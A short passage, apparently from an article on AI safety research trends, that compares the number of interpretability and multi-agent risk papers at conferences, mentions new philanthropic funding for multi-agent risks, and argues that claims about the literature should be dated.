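New research could reverse the comparison with interpretability too. If the number of interpretability papers stayed the same, another 86 multi-agent papers would lower the ratio of interpretability to multi-agent conference papers from 14.6 to 5. Funding for such work is starting to appear. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, now includes multi-agent risks among the aims of its research agenda on AI systems that surpass human abilities.

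Every claim should include a date for the same reason. Three-quarters of the safety papers in the conference count appeared in 2025 and 2026, so a claim based on the literature as of 2024 would take in only a quarter of them.
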